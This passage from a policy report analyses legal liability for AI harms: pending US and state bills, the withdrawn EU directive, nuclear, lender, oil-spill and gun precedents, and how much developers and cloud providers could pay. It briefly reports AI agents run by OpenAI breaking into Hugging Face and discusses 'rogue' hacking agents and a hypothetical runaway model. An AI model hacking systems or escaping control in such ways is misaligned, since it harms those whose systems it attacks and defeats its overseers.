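| Cloud company that sells access to another company's model | Usually exempt | Could be liable |
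| Passive investor | Not covered | Not covered |

The product liability bill defines distributors broadly enough to include companies that host a model for third parties or provide access to it through their own software. Amazon, for example, gives its cloud customers access to Claude. If a defect in Claude injured someone, Amazon might have to pay all the damages, provided its own conduct was a sufficiently direct cause. It could then ask Anthropic to repay a share.

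The outcome is less clear if Amazon only rented machines to Anthropic, which then served the model to its own customers. Amazon could argue that Anthropic was making the model available, and the victims could reply that Amazon was hosting it. A legislature adopting this bill would do well to settle the point, because hyperscalers earn a great deal from both kinds of business.

The exemption in the strict liability bill does not protect a company from claims under other laws. If a state passed both bills, victims of a catastrophe could sue the developer under strict liability and a cloud distributor under product liability. They would need to prove a defect only in the claim against the distributor.

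### What Congress is considering

President Trump's administration wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 29 September 2026, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House that Trump called "morally binding". The commitments do not give victims a right to sue if a company breaks them.

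Experts disagree about how adequate existing law is. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm praised the flexibility of tort law at a Senate hearing the next day. But he also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, and warned that hacking laws may fail because they require proof of intent. Weil (2026) is more critical of the current rules and proposes three changes to them in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*.

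Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, chaired the hearing and used it to promote a bill he had written with Chris Murphy, a Democrat. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the main federal hacking law. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a developer could face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the senators had introduced the bill by 1 October.

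OpenAI both built and ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so a law like this could have covered it as both developer and operator. A company that only rented out the machines would be neither in any ordinary sense.

A week after the hearing, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm done by their agents. As of 7 October, it was a discussion draft, which a legislator publishes for comment before introducing a bill.

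Trahan has also backed a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Capitol Releases reports that it would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to a new Commerce Department official. An audit might prevent an accident or later help a victim prove a case, but the CLAIM Act is the proposal aimed at helping victims collect damages.

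Other proposals would extend liability to deployers. The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft from March 2026, would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, takes a similar approach. It would class AI systems as products, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025).

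### A federal duty of care that could override state law

The proposal with the most powerful backers could also do the most to weaken state laws. Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill on catastrophic AI risks. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. Negotiators had not published a text by mid-September.

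A duty of care sets a standard for a company's behavior, but it helps victims only if they can sue when the company breaches it. If the government alone could enforce the new duty, a careless developer might have to change its model or pay a fine without compensating anyone.

The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. If it overrode any state version of the institute's strict liability bill, victims would lose the chance to recover without proving fault. The effect would be much larger if Congress also blocked ordinary negligence and product liability claims involving AI. That could remove the claims Garcia brought against Google and those against OpenAI and Microsoft in the Adams case.

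Congress could avoid this by expressly preserving those claims. An earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden some state AI laws but kept common-law remedies, including product liability claims, according to a guide from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026).

Congress has little time left to pass these proposals. Any that have not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

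### Bills that would protect developers

An Illinois bill would do almost the opposite of the institute's proposal for harms of nearly the same scale. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would free frontier developers from liability for "critical harms". These include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, at least $1 billion of property damage, and the use of AI to develop weapons such as biological or nuclear weapons.

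To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must have published a safety protocol and a transparency report. It could also satisfy the publication requirement by agreeing to follow EU safety rules or reaching a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

A developer that was merely careless would therefore owe nothing. In the $100 billion example, the lab could skip the $300 million precaution and still be protected unless a court found that reckless. Documents that serve as a safety check under SB 53 would help developers avoid paying victims under SB 3444.

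OpenAI supports the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The best argument for such a shield is that it rewards developers for publishing safety information and protects them from ruin over an honest mistake. But a legislature could reward disclosure with more limited protection, such as a cap on damages, and still leave careless developers with something to lose.

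The shield protects developers but does not mention their suppliers. Victims who could not sue the developer would have more reason to sue its cloud provider, although they would still have to show that the provider itself had done something wrong. The bill was still pending in April 2026 and will lapse if the legislature does not pass it before the current General Assembly ends in January 2027.

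### Europe's withdrawn directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to sue over AI under national negligence law. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken certain duties, a court could also have presumed, under some conditions, that this fault caused what the AI system did. The disclosure rules applied to companies that provided or used high-risk systems, and nothing in the proposal made compute providers liable for their customers' models.

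The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. The EU's new Product Liability Directive is still going ahead, but businesses cannot claim under it. They will have to seek compensation under national law, without the withdrawn directive's rules that would have made it easier to prove what went wrong.

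## What happened when other industries made suppliers and financiers liable?

The AI bills that exempt cloud providers have a precedent in nuclear power, where the law has long made the plant's operator liable and exempted its suppliers. In other industries, upstream companies have sometimes had to pay for harm or defend lawsuits over it. Around 1990, American courts began to hold some banks liable for their borrowers' pollution, and oil companies have paid into an international fund for tanker spills since the 1970s. Gun makers faced many lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns until Congress gave them immunity.

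### Nuclear power: the operator pays

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because it believed electricity companies and reactor makers would stay out of nuclear power unless the law limited their liability. Under the act, a reactor's owner assumes all liability for radioactive harm to the public and, after a severe release, must give up most of its legal defences. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the layers of funding that cover this liability.

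| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The site's insurers | $500 million |
| Pooled payments | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15 billion |
| Surcharge of 5% | The same owners, up to $7.9 million more per reactor | $0.75 billion |
| Anything above that | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed sum |

The industry therefore owes at most about $16.3 billion for an accident at one reactor. Owners need not pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, and at that rate victims would wait more than six years for the full pooled payments.

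American law does not formally forbid lawsuits against reactor makers, but the operator's cover pays whatever they owe. Three international conventions go further and generally let victims sue only the operator, an arrangement known as channelling. Channelling gives victims an obvious defendant and saves insurers from having to cover several companies for the same accident. Under a similar law in Japan, victims of the 2011 Fukushima disaster could claim only from the operator, Tepco, and not from General Electric, which had designed reactors at the plant. Tepco needed government money to pay the victims.

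Trout considers the American nuclear liability system a successful precedent for AI, partly because its insurers work to prevent accidents. A single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, provides the liability cover. Its engineers inspect the plants, and no rival can win customers by inspecting less. The operators' own mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. When managers at one company ignored its warnings, the institute passed the warnings to the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and two top executives lost their jobs.

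The pooled payments give operators a reason to support this policing, because each of them pays for the others' accidents. They give an operator much less reason to worry about its own plant. The owner of a single reactor would pay the pool at most $166 million, whether the meltdown happened at its own plant or elsewhere. That would be less than 0.2% of the damage from a $100 billion accident. The owner would also lose an expensive plant, and the NRC can shut down a dangerous reactor before an accident. These are probably stronger reasons for care than having to compensate the public.

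No American accident has needed the pooled money. The largest set of claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. The total came to about $71 million, roughly half of the $140 million that private insurers had available at the time. The system handled a small accident well, though the last lawsuit did not end until 2003.

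A large nuclear accident could do more damage than the industry would have to pay for. Fukushima involved three reactors and did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The industry's limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, and Congress would have to decide what to do about the rest. Critics call the limit a subsidy because the industry would not pay the full cost of the worst accidents it could cause. Supporters reply that victims who had to rely on ordinary lawsuits might be paid later, or not at all.

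Trout defends a cap by arguing that a company can never pay more than it has. If the law sets the cap well above what a company could pay and makes the company buy insurance up to the cap, victims gain. This defence fails when the company is worth more than the cap, because the cap then protects money that victims could have collected.

Congress has found another way to discipline the contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites. The government pays all the damages they owe to the public, up to $16.6 billion per accident. But it can fine contractors for breaking safety rules, and employees who knowingly break them can face criminal charges.

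Nuclear suppliers may have to contribute money even where they are not liable. The United States belongs to a convention whose members help pay for one another's accidents once a country's own compensation runs out. A 2007 law requires American suppliers of nuclear equipment and services to cover the US contribution. In February 2025, the Department of Energy was still working out how to divide the cost among them.

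Lenders can also hesitate when the law seems to protect them. In March 2026, Japan agreed to help finance $40 billion of small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama. By July, the deal had stalled because Japanese lenders feared liability for a meltdown, according to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026). US officials had assured them only verbally that they would owe nothing. Putting the promise into legal terms could take months or years.

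### India's experiment with supplier liability

India broke with the usual practice in 2010 with its Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act, which made the operator compensate victims but let it recover the money from a supplier whose actions had caused the accident. Those actions included supplying equipment with "patent or latent defects", according to The South First's *Modi's SHANTI Bill promises peace for nuclear suppliers*. Many Indians remembered the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, which killed thousands of people, and did not want to let foreign companies off again. The Bharatiya Janata Party, then in opposition, joined left-wing parties in resisting attempts to weaken the clause.

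An operator owed victims at most 15 billion rupees, or about $170 million, so it could not reclaim more than that from a supplier. That is small compared with the billions of dollars a large reactor costs. But the act also preserved ordinary tort claims, and suppliers feared that victims would use them to sue for unlimited damages. Uncertainty about those claims may have worried suppliers more than the capped amount they might owe an operator.

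No American company has built a reactor in India since then, while Russia's state-owned Rosatom has kept building at Kudankulam in the south. This fits the theory that supplier liability drives away private companies and leaves the market to state-backed ones. But World Nuclear News' *India's Lok Sabha passes SHANTI atomic energy bill* points to another barrier, a 1962 law that let only government-owned companies own and run nuclear plants. Because both laws were in force, nobody can tell how many more reactors India would have built without the liability rule.

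In December 2025, a BJP government replaced both laws with the SHANTI Act. The act opens the industry to private companies and removes the operator's automatic right to recover money from suppliers, as Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025) explains. An operator that wants this right must now negotiate for it.

The act also sets new limits on what operators owe, from $11 million for the smallest reactors to $340 million for the largest, according to Mondaq's *Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill 2025*. The government pays the difference between an operator's limit and 300 million special drawing rights, an International Monetary Fund unit worth roughly $1.40. Victims can therefore count on about $420 million, less than half of 1% of the damage at Fukushima, plus any help from other countries under the convention.

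An opinion article in The Wire, *Modi's SHANTI Bill promises peace for nuclear suppliers*, argues that the reform went too far because it also closes off the tort claims against operators that the 2010 law had allowed. Victims have lost a possible way to get more compensation, and suppliers have less reason to fear the cost of a defective part.

The reform may eventually show how much supplier liability mattered. CSIS's *Back in Play* says American companies can now compete to sell reactors and fuel in India. It also says a nuclear boom is unlikely, because renewable energy with storage is usually cheaper. If American companies still sell no reactors there, the reactors' cost was probably a bigger obstacle than the 2010 law.

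### When American banks had to clean up pollution

Bank liability for pollution is the closest precedent for making a cloud provider pay, and researchers have measured some of its effects. The Superfund law (CERCLA) dates from 1980, after a neighbourhood in upstate New York turned out to be built on an old chemical dump. It makes the owners and operators of a polluted site strictly liable for the cleanup, usually jointly and severally, with no upper limit. In the mid-1990s, the average cleanup cost about $25 million to $30 million.

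Banks often have a claim on a borrower's land as security for a loan. The law exempted them from liability as long as they did not participate in managing the site, but Congress did not explain what counted as participation. In 1985, a Pennsylvania court let banks give borrowers financial advice and monitor their sites, provided they stayed out of daily operations. The next year, a Maryland court was stricter with a bank that had seized a polluted property and kept it for nearly four years. *Lenders and environmental policies* (Erdevig, 1991) reports that the bank had to pay more than $500,000.

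*United States v. Fleet Factors* (1990) alarmed lenders more than any other case. Fleet had lent money to a cloth-printing company in Georgia that went bankrupt, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later found hazardous waste at the company's plant. A federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, ruled that a lender could be liable if it was involved enough in a borrower's finances to be able to influence how the borrower handled waste, even if the lender made no decisions about waste itself.

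The judges expected this rule to make banks inspect a borrower's waste systems before lending, charge more if the systems were poor, and insist on improvements. Opponents argued that if involvement made banks liable, they would instead avoid troubled borrowers or demand their money back.

*The Legal Case Against Lender Liability* (Fogarty, 1991) argued that both sides had misread the ruling. Fogarty, an EPA lawyer writing in a personal capacity, pointed out that the court had only refused to end the case before trial. The court's test required the lender to have taken part in managing the borrower's finances. A bank that could have intervened but never did would not be liable. Later in 1990, another federal appeals court ruled that lenders were safe unless they had actually managed the site.

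Banks became more cautious anyway. Erdevig, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reported that Midwestern banks were generally unwilling to lend to businesses that handled hazardous materials. Some gave up their claims on land to avoid being treated as its owners. One bank took a loss on a loan rather than take possession of the scrapyard that secured it. These are anecdotes, but they show how unlimited liability could change a bank's decisions when previously it could lose little more than the money it had lent.

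Environmental liability affected borrowers less than these stories suggest. *The Impact of Environmental Liability on Access to Capital for Small Business* (U.S. Small Business Administration, 1996) reports a survey of 1,322 small firms, in which more than one in ten loan applicants thought environmental liability had made it harder to get money. Firms with higher environmental risks were generally more likely to be rejected by at least one lender. But the risk did not significantly affect whether they got the full amount or completed their projects, except among manufacturers. The survey did not establish whether risky firms paid higher interest, and some firms that worried about liability had never applied for a loan.

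The regional results also cast doubt on how much *Fleet Factors* restricted lending. The ruling was binding in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. In the survey region that included those states, no more than 4% of firms reported a barrier, compared with at least 15% in four other regions, including the industrial Midwest. Old industrial sites may have affected lending more than which court's rule applied, although banks outside the Southeast could have feared that their own courts would follow the decision.

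Congress settled the dispute in 1996. *CERCLA's New Safe Harbors for Banks, Lenders, and Fiduciaries* (Buzbee, 1996) describes the changes as the law's first significant amendments in a decade. A lender was no longer liable merely because it could influence a borrower. It could inspect a site, write environmental conditions into the loan and demand a cleanup without losing its exemption. It became liable only if it took charge of waste or environmental compliance, or ran the site as a manager would.

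### What happened to pollution

The 1996 law created a natural experiment because it changed the rules most in the three *Fleet Factors* states, where lenders had faced the strictest standard. *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon 2021) compared industrial sites in those states with sites elsewhere, before and after the change. In Pitchford's model, a liable lender charges more, which leaves the borrower with less to lose, so reducing lender liability should make borrowers more careful.

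Borrowers became less careful. On-site pollution rose by 13.7% compared with sites elsewhere, and a site became 17.5% more likely to break at least one environmental rule in a given year. *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (2026), a later version of the paper, finds that firms cut their investment in pollution control by 14.7%, while production and employment changed little.

This method can separate the effect of the law from national trends, but it assumes that pollution would have changed at the same rate in both groups of states without the law. Bellon's checks support that assumption. Pollution had not been rising faster in the three states before 1996, and chimney emissions, which the Superfund law did not cover, did not clearly change afterwards. If lenders elsewhere had also feared the *Fleet Factors* rule, the comparison would understate the effect of removing it.

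Pollution rose more at firms close to bankruptcy and at firms that handled more dangerous chemicals. This fits Shavell's judgment-proof argument, because a nearly bankrupt firm has little of its own to lose. The later version also finds that lenders facing more liability charged more for loans, as Pitchford assumed, and may have used shorter loans to monitor borrowers. A bank can insist on changes before it renews a loan, and shorter loans come up for renewal sooner.

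The study is good evidence that making a financier liable can reduce harm. But it covers a change in one direction, in three states, and it measures a kind of harm that happens often enough to be counted. It does not show whether liable lenders would have prevented rare disasters, or whether the benefits of cleaner sites outweighed the higher cost of loans.

The 1996 law also shows why permission to monitor is not enough. It made inspections legally safe for banks, which should have led to more inspections. But it also removed much of the banks' financial reason to care about the results, and pollution rose.

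### Oil companies pay for tanker spills

A tanker often belongs to a company that owns nothing else, so the company may be unable to pay for a large spill. After the *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, governments negotiated treaties to deal with this problem. The shipowner is strictly liable up to a limit that rises with the size of the ship, with a maximum that is now about $125 million, and owners of all but the smaller tankers must carry insurance.

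If the damage is greater, an international fund brings the total up to about $285 million. Some countries have also joined a supplementary fund that raises the total to about $1 billion. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year pay for these funds, in proportion to how much they receive. The United States never joined and has its own fund, which gets much of its money from a tax on each barrel of oil.

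An oil company pays the same contribution whether it hires well-maintained tankers or rusting ones, so the funds help compensate victims but give each company little reason to choose safer ships. The funds can also run short. When the *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, the treaties made about €172 million available, but Spanish courts later put the losses at roughly €1.5 billion. The supplementary fund didn't open until 2005, so it couldn't help those victims.

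The treaties also stop victims from suing the company that hired the ship, unless that company caused the damage intentionally or recklessly. France's highest court applied this exception in 2012 in a case about the *Erika*, which broke apart off Brittany in 1999. The court held that the oil company Total had been reckless in inspecting the ship before hiring it, and Total had to share responsibility for the damage. A customer that checks a supplier can therefore become liable for checking badly, but ordinary mistakes aren't enough if the court requires recklessness.

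Large tanker spills fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about two a year in the 2010s. The liability treaties may have contributed to the decline, but governments also required double hulls, inspected ships in port and improved navigation rules during those decades.

### Immunity for gun makers

In the late 1990s, more than 30 American cities and counties sued the gun industry. Many argued that manufacturers kept supplying dealers who sold to criminals. In response, Smith & Wesson agreed with the federal government in 2000 to add safety locks and impose stricter rules on its dealers. Gun owners boycotted the company. In 2001 its parent, which had paid about $112 million for it in 1987, sold it for $15 million. The threat of liability persuaded one supplier to change its practices, but customers could punish it by buying from competitors that had not changed theirs.

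Action against dealers had more measurable results. Police in Chicago, Detroit and Gary, Indiana, sent undercover officers to buy guns from suspect dealers, and the cities then sued some of them. Public health researchers led by Daniel Webster found in 2006 that the flow of new guns to criminals fell abruptly by almost half in Chicago and more gradually in Detroit, but did not change significantly in Gary. Because the cities combined stings with lawsuits, the study cannot isolate the effect of liability.

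Congress ended most of these cases with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act in 2005. Its supporters argued that a company selling a legal product that works as designed should not have to pay for a stranger's crime. The act generally protects gun makers and sellers from lawsuits over criminal misuse, but victims can still sue:

- a seller who hands a gun to someone it should know is likely to misuse it
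- a maker or seller that knowingly breaks a law on selling or marketing guns, if this leads to the harm
- a maker whose defective gun injures someone during normal use, unless someone fired it deliberately while committing a crime.

The exception for violations of the law has been the most important. Families of children and teachers killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School sued Remington, which made the rifle, alleging that its advertising encouraged violence. Connecticut's highest court let the case continue in 2019 because such advertising could violate the state's law on unfair business practices. Remington later went bankrupt, but its insurers agreed in 2022 to pay the families $73 million. Since 2021, New York and several other states have passed laws that give victims more ways to use this exception.

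The immunity's effect on gun deaths is hard to measure because it began in every state at once, leaving researchers no states without it for comparison. Its effect on compensation is clearer, because shooters can rarely pay much. When the shooter is dead or in prison and the gunmaker is immune, the victims or the public usually bear the cost.

### What carries over to AI

Nuclear law bars accident victims from collecting from suppliers such as General Electric, but in return it makes the operator liable and requires money to be set aside to pay victims. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would shield AI suppliers from liability without requiring developers to carry insurance, so victims would get only part of what nuclear law provides. A cap on liability would also need to reflect how rich AI developers have become. A $16 billion cap would help victims of a poor start-up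 if it came with insurance, but it would protect most of the assets of a company like Anthropic.

The evidence from banks supports upstream liability more strongly than Pitchford's model does, but a cloud provider would find it harder to act as lenders did. A bank can send an engineer to test a borrower's soil, while a provider would have to rely on independent audits of a customer's model. Short contracts would help, because a provider could demand better safety before each renewal. Anthropic's commitments to Google and Amazon run for years, so those providers would need to write safety conditions into the contracts.

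Lawmakers could also improve on the 1996 compromise by protecting cloud providers from liability for inspecting their customers, as Congress did for banks, and penalizing providers that fail to check.

The reactions of India's suppliers, Midwestern banks and Japanese lenders suggest that companies fear unclear liability as well as large bills. An AI law that named the upstream companies it covered and stated how much they could owe might drive away less business than a vague rule. The oil funds offer a more predictable alternative, since each contributor's share depends on a quantity officials can measure. Governments could charge for chips or computing similarly, but a flat charge would do little to make any particular customer safer.

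### Where the comparisons fail

A nuclear plant stays in one place, has one licensed operator and leaves measurable radiation if it fails, so victims know whom to sue. An AI model can run in many data centres at once, and its developer, a business that modified it and the person who gave it a task might all have contributed to the harm. Channelling every claim to the developer would still simplify the lawsuit, but it would give the business and the user less reason to be careful.

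Nuclear operators can also spread the cost of an accident over 95 reactors. There are far fewer frontier developers, and their models might share a flaw that causes many accidents at once. A tanker can spill no more oil than it carries, which helps insurers estimate the worst case, but nobody can put a similar limit on the damage a capable AI agent might do.

Pollution is easier to study than an AI catastrophe because it happens every year at thousands of sites. Bellon could see whether a liability rule was working before a bankrupt firm left a huge bill unpaid. Because AI disasters are rare, lawmakers would have to judge a rule by smaller accidents or by whether companies take precautions.

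The gun cases fit chip makers better than cloud providers. Gun makers and chip makers such as Nvidia lose control of their products when they sell them. A cloud provider keeps control of the computers it rents out, so it has a weaker claim to the kind of immunity Congress gave gun makers.

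## How much of a catastrophe could the whole supply chain pay for?

The Fukushima nuclear accident did more than $90 billion of damage, and the plant's operator could not pay for all of it. The richest AI developers and their suppliers could probably together pay for an accident of that size, but not for one as costly as Covid-19. The amount they can pay limits both how much victims would receive and how much care the threat of liability can produce.

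### How large could the losses be?

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, compares possible AI disasters with Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage in 2005, and Covid-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Friedman argues that someone could use AI to spread a virus deadlier than Covid-19, or to damage infrastructure more widely than a hurricane could.

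In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. He expects the damages would bankrupt the company responsible and exceed any plausible insurance policy, but he doesn't estimate the total.

Government agencies' standard way to value deaths is based on what people would pay to avoid a small risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American regulators generally use figures somewhat above $10 million per death, so they would count a million deaths as a loss of at least $10 trillion.

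Courts instead base damages mainly on the income the dead person would have earned and on what the family has lost, so awards are often much lower. But even at an average of $2 million per family, the companies would owe $2 trillion.

### What do the companies have?

Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments when it filed to go public, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). The offering then raised $81.3 billion. Some of that probably went to existing shareholders, since Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says they would be selling shares too. Anthropic therefore has very roughly $200 billion.

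OpenAI had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September 2026, according to 慢富生活's *OpenAI账面超千亿现金，照现在的烧钱速度还能撑多久？* (2026). This figure is less certain than Anthropic's because the source is an AI-written summary of a Chinese news report. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, as Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'*.

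The hyperscalers are richer, but they don't keep most of their wealth in cash. Trout found in mid-2025 that Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each had net assets (what they own minus what they owe) and annual revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars. But at the end of June 2026, Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies with more cash than Anthropic, according to Williams' *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). To pay a very large judgment, Amazon or Microsoft would have to borrow, issue shares, sell property or pay over many years.

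Insurance would add little. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of liability cover. American property and casualty insurers have about $1.1 trillion of surplus capital, but they also need it for hurricanes, fires and car crashes.

Suppose Amazon and Google could each pay $400 billion, roughly the scale Trout describes. The table shows the largest share of the loss that victims could collect from different defendants.

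| Loss | Anthropic alone ($200 billion) | Small start-up and Google ($400 billion) | Anthropic, Amazon and Google ($1 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Katrina: $125 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A $1 trillion disaster | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| A million deaths: $10 trillion | 2% | 4% | 10% |
| US cost of Covid-19: $16 trillion | 1% | 3% | 6% |

Making suppliers liable helps a great deal in paying for a $1 trillion disaster, but the victims of a pandemic would still bear most of the loss, whichever companies are liable.

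### Could each developer pay $20 billion?

In his 2025 paper, Trout tested whether frontier AI companies could survive a sudden $20 billion liability. He chose that sum because it was about the most that insurers could cover.

Trout thought it extremely unlikely that the bill would bankrupt Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft. Smaller firms such as Mistral and Cohere would probably fail. Anthropic probably would too, unless its investors put in more money. OpenAI was unlikely to have enough cash to pay, and he could not tell whether its backers would rescue it or rush to sell their shares. xAI looked safer than the other start-ups because it was backed by Elon Musk's fortune and might own the chips in its Colossus data centre.

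The largest independent developers have since become far richer, so Trout's doubts now apply mainly to smaller companies. Anthropic could now pay $20 billion about ten times over, and OpenAI about five times. xAI belongs to SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Trout concluded that inability to pay was not the industry's main problem. He doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident, because the race for market share mattered more to them. OpenAI now has more than $80 billion, and the allegations about its conduct before the Hugging Face break-in suggest that Trout may be right. But his example is less useful for judging larger disasters, because a company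 that could easily pay $20 billion might still be able to pay only a small fraction of $10 trillion.

### A precaution worth $100 billion that nobody buys

In the earlier $100 billion example, making the cloud provider liable was enough to get the precaution taken. It may not be enough if the harm is a hundred times larger.

Suppose a lab's model has a 2% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, and a $20 billion precaution would lower the chance to 1%. The precaution would prevent $100 billion of expected harm, five times what it costs. But the lab and its provider can pay only $1 trillion between them. The precaution would therefore reduce their expected payments by only $10 billion, half of what it costs, so they skip it.

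Upstream liability still makes a difference here. If the lab has $10 billion and is the only company liable, the precaution is worth $100 million to it. If the provider is liable too, the two companies together would spend up to 100 times as much, or $10 billion. They would buy a $5 billion precaution that the lab alone would have refused, but they would pay for the $20 billion one only if they had at least $2 trillion to lose.

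In Shavell's model, a defendant has no financial reason to care about harm beyond what it can lose. Here the lab and its provider can lose at most a tenth of the harm, so they value the precaution at a tenth of its true worth.

Liability gives companies even less incentive to take precautions that limit the damage without making an accident less likely. Suppose the lab could build an emergency system that would stop a runaway model sooner, reducing the harm from $10 trillion to $2 trillion. At a 2% chance of an accident, the system would prevent $160 billion of expected harm. But it would save the lab and its provider nothing, because an accident would cost them the same $1 trillion with or without it. Weil makes the same point about any company that a disaster would bankrupt.

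The defendants may also go ahead with projects they should abandon. Without the precaution, the model causes $200 billion of expected harm, but the lab and its provider expect to pay only $20 billion. If they expect to earn $50 billion from the model, they will build it.

Shareholders, though, could lose more than victims can collect. If the lab and its provider had a combined market value of $5 trillion, and a disaster would wipe it all out, the $20 billion precaution would save shareholders $50 billion in expected losses, so they should want it.

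### Why victims could not collect a company's market value

Share prices depend on expected profits, which can change quickly. Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, according to Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026). By 2 December it was worth about $1.4 trillion, as Dina reports, so it lost over $600 billion of market value in two weeks without any disaster. Both valuations are higher than the $1.1 trillion mentioned earlier, probably because they count more of the shares that Anthropic has promised to employees and others.

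A catastrophe caused by one of its models would do far more damage. Customers might leave, and governments might ban the model. Other AI companies could suffer too. After Fukushima, Japan shut down nearly all its nuclear reactors for several years, including those of companies not involved in the accident. If governments reacted to an AI disaster the same way, Amazon and Google would lose business from their other AI customers just as victims were asking them to pay. Their stakes in Anthropic would lose much of their value at the same time.

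After a disaster, a developer facing a catastrophic judgment would also have trouble raising money, because few people would buy its shares. OpenAI has struggled to raise money even in normal times. It was seeking $20 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had reportedly raised $11 billion by early November, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). A month later, it had given investors more time.

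Selling the developer's property wouldn't bring in much either. OpenAI spent $46 million on buildings and equipment in one quarter, according to Dina's *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (2026). Most of a developer's value lies in its models, software and staff. A model that has just caused a catastrophe may have no buyers. The staff can leave, and California, where many of them work, doesn't enforce noncompete agreements.

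#### Assets that belong to someone else

Developers increasingly rely on chips they do not own. Augment Pulse's *Anthropic's S-1 reconstructed from the record* describes a reported deal worth about $36 billion, in which a company created for the deal borrows money, buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic went bankrupt, the chips could not be sold to compensate its victims, because they would belong to the leasing company, whose lenders would normally have first claim on them.

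This is an ordinary way to finance expensive equipment, and nothing suggests that Anthropic chose it to avoid paying victims. It still keeps victims from claiming the chips, much as the New York taxi owners protected their cabs by putting them in separate companies. A hyperscaler could protect its data centres in a similar way.

#### Other creditors

Lenders with a claim on particular property are paid from it before accident victims get anything. Victims usually share what is left with the company's other creditors.

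Anthropic could owe those creditors a great deal. Its filing lists $630 billion of computing contracts, according to Tully, and Anthropic cannot cancel about $441 billion of that. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

Suppose Anthropic caused a disaster as costly as Hurricane Katrina, lost its customers and went bankrupt with $200 billion left. Victims would claim $125 billion and suppliers $441 billion. If the two groups shared the money in proportion to their claims, victims would get about $44 billion, or 35% of what they were owed. Victims would probably get more, because suppliers could rent the machines to someone else and would have to reduce their claims accordingly. Still, a company that seems able to pay for such a disaster on its own might not be able to compensate victims fully unless its suppliers were liable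 too.

#### Government rescues

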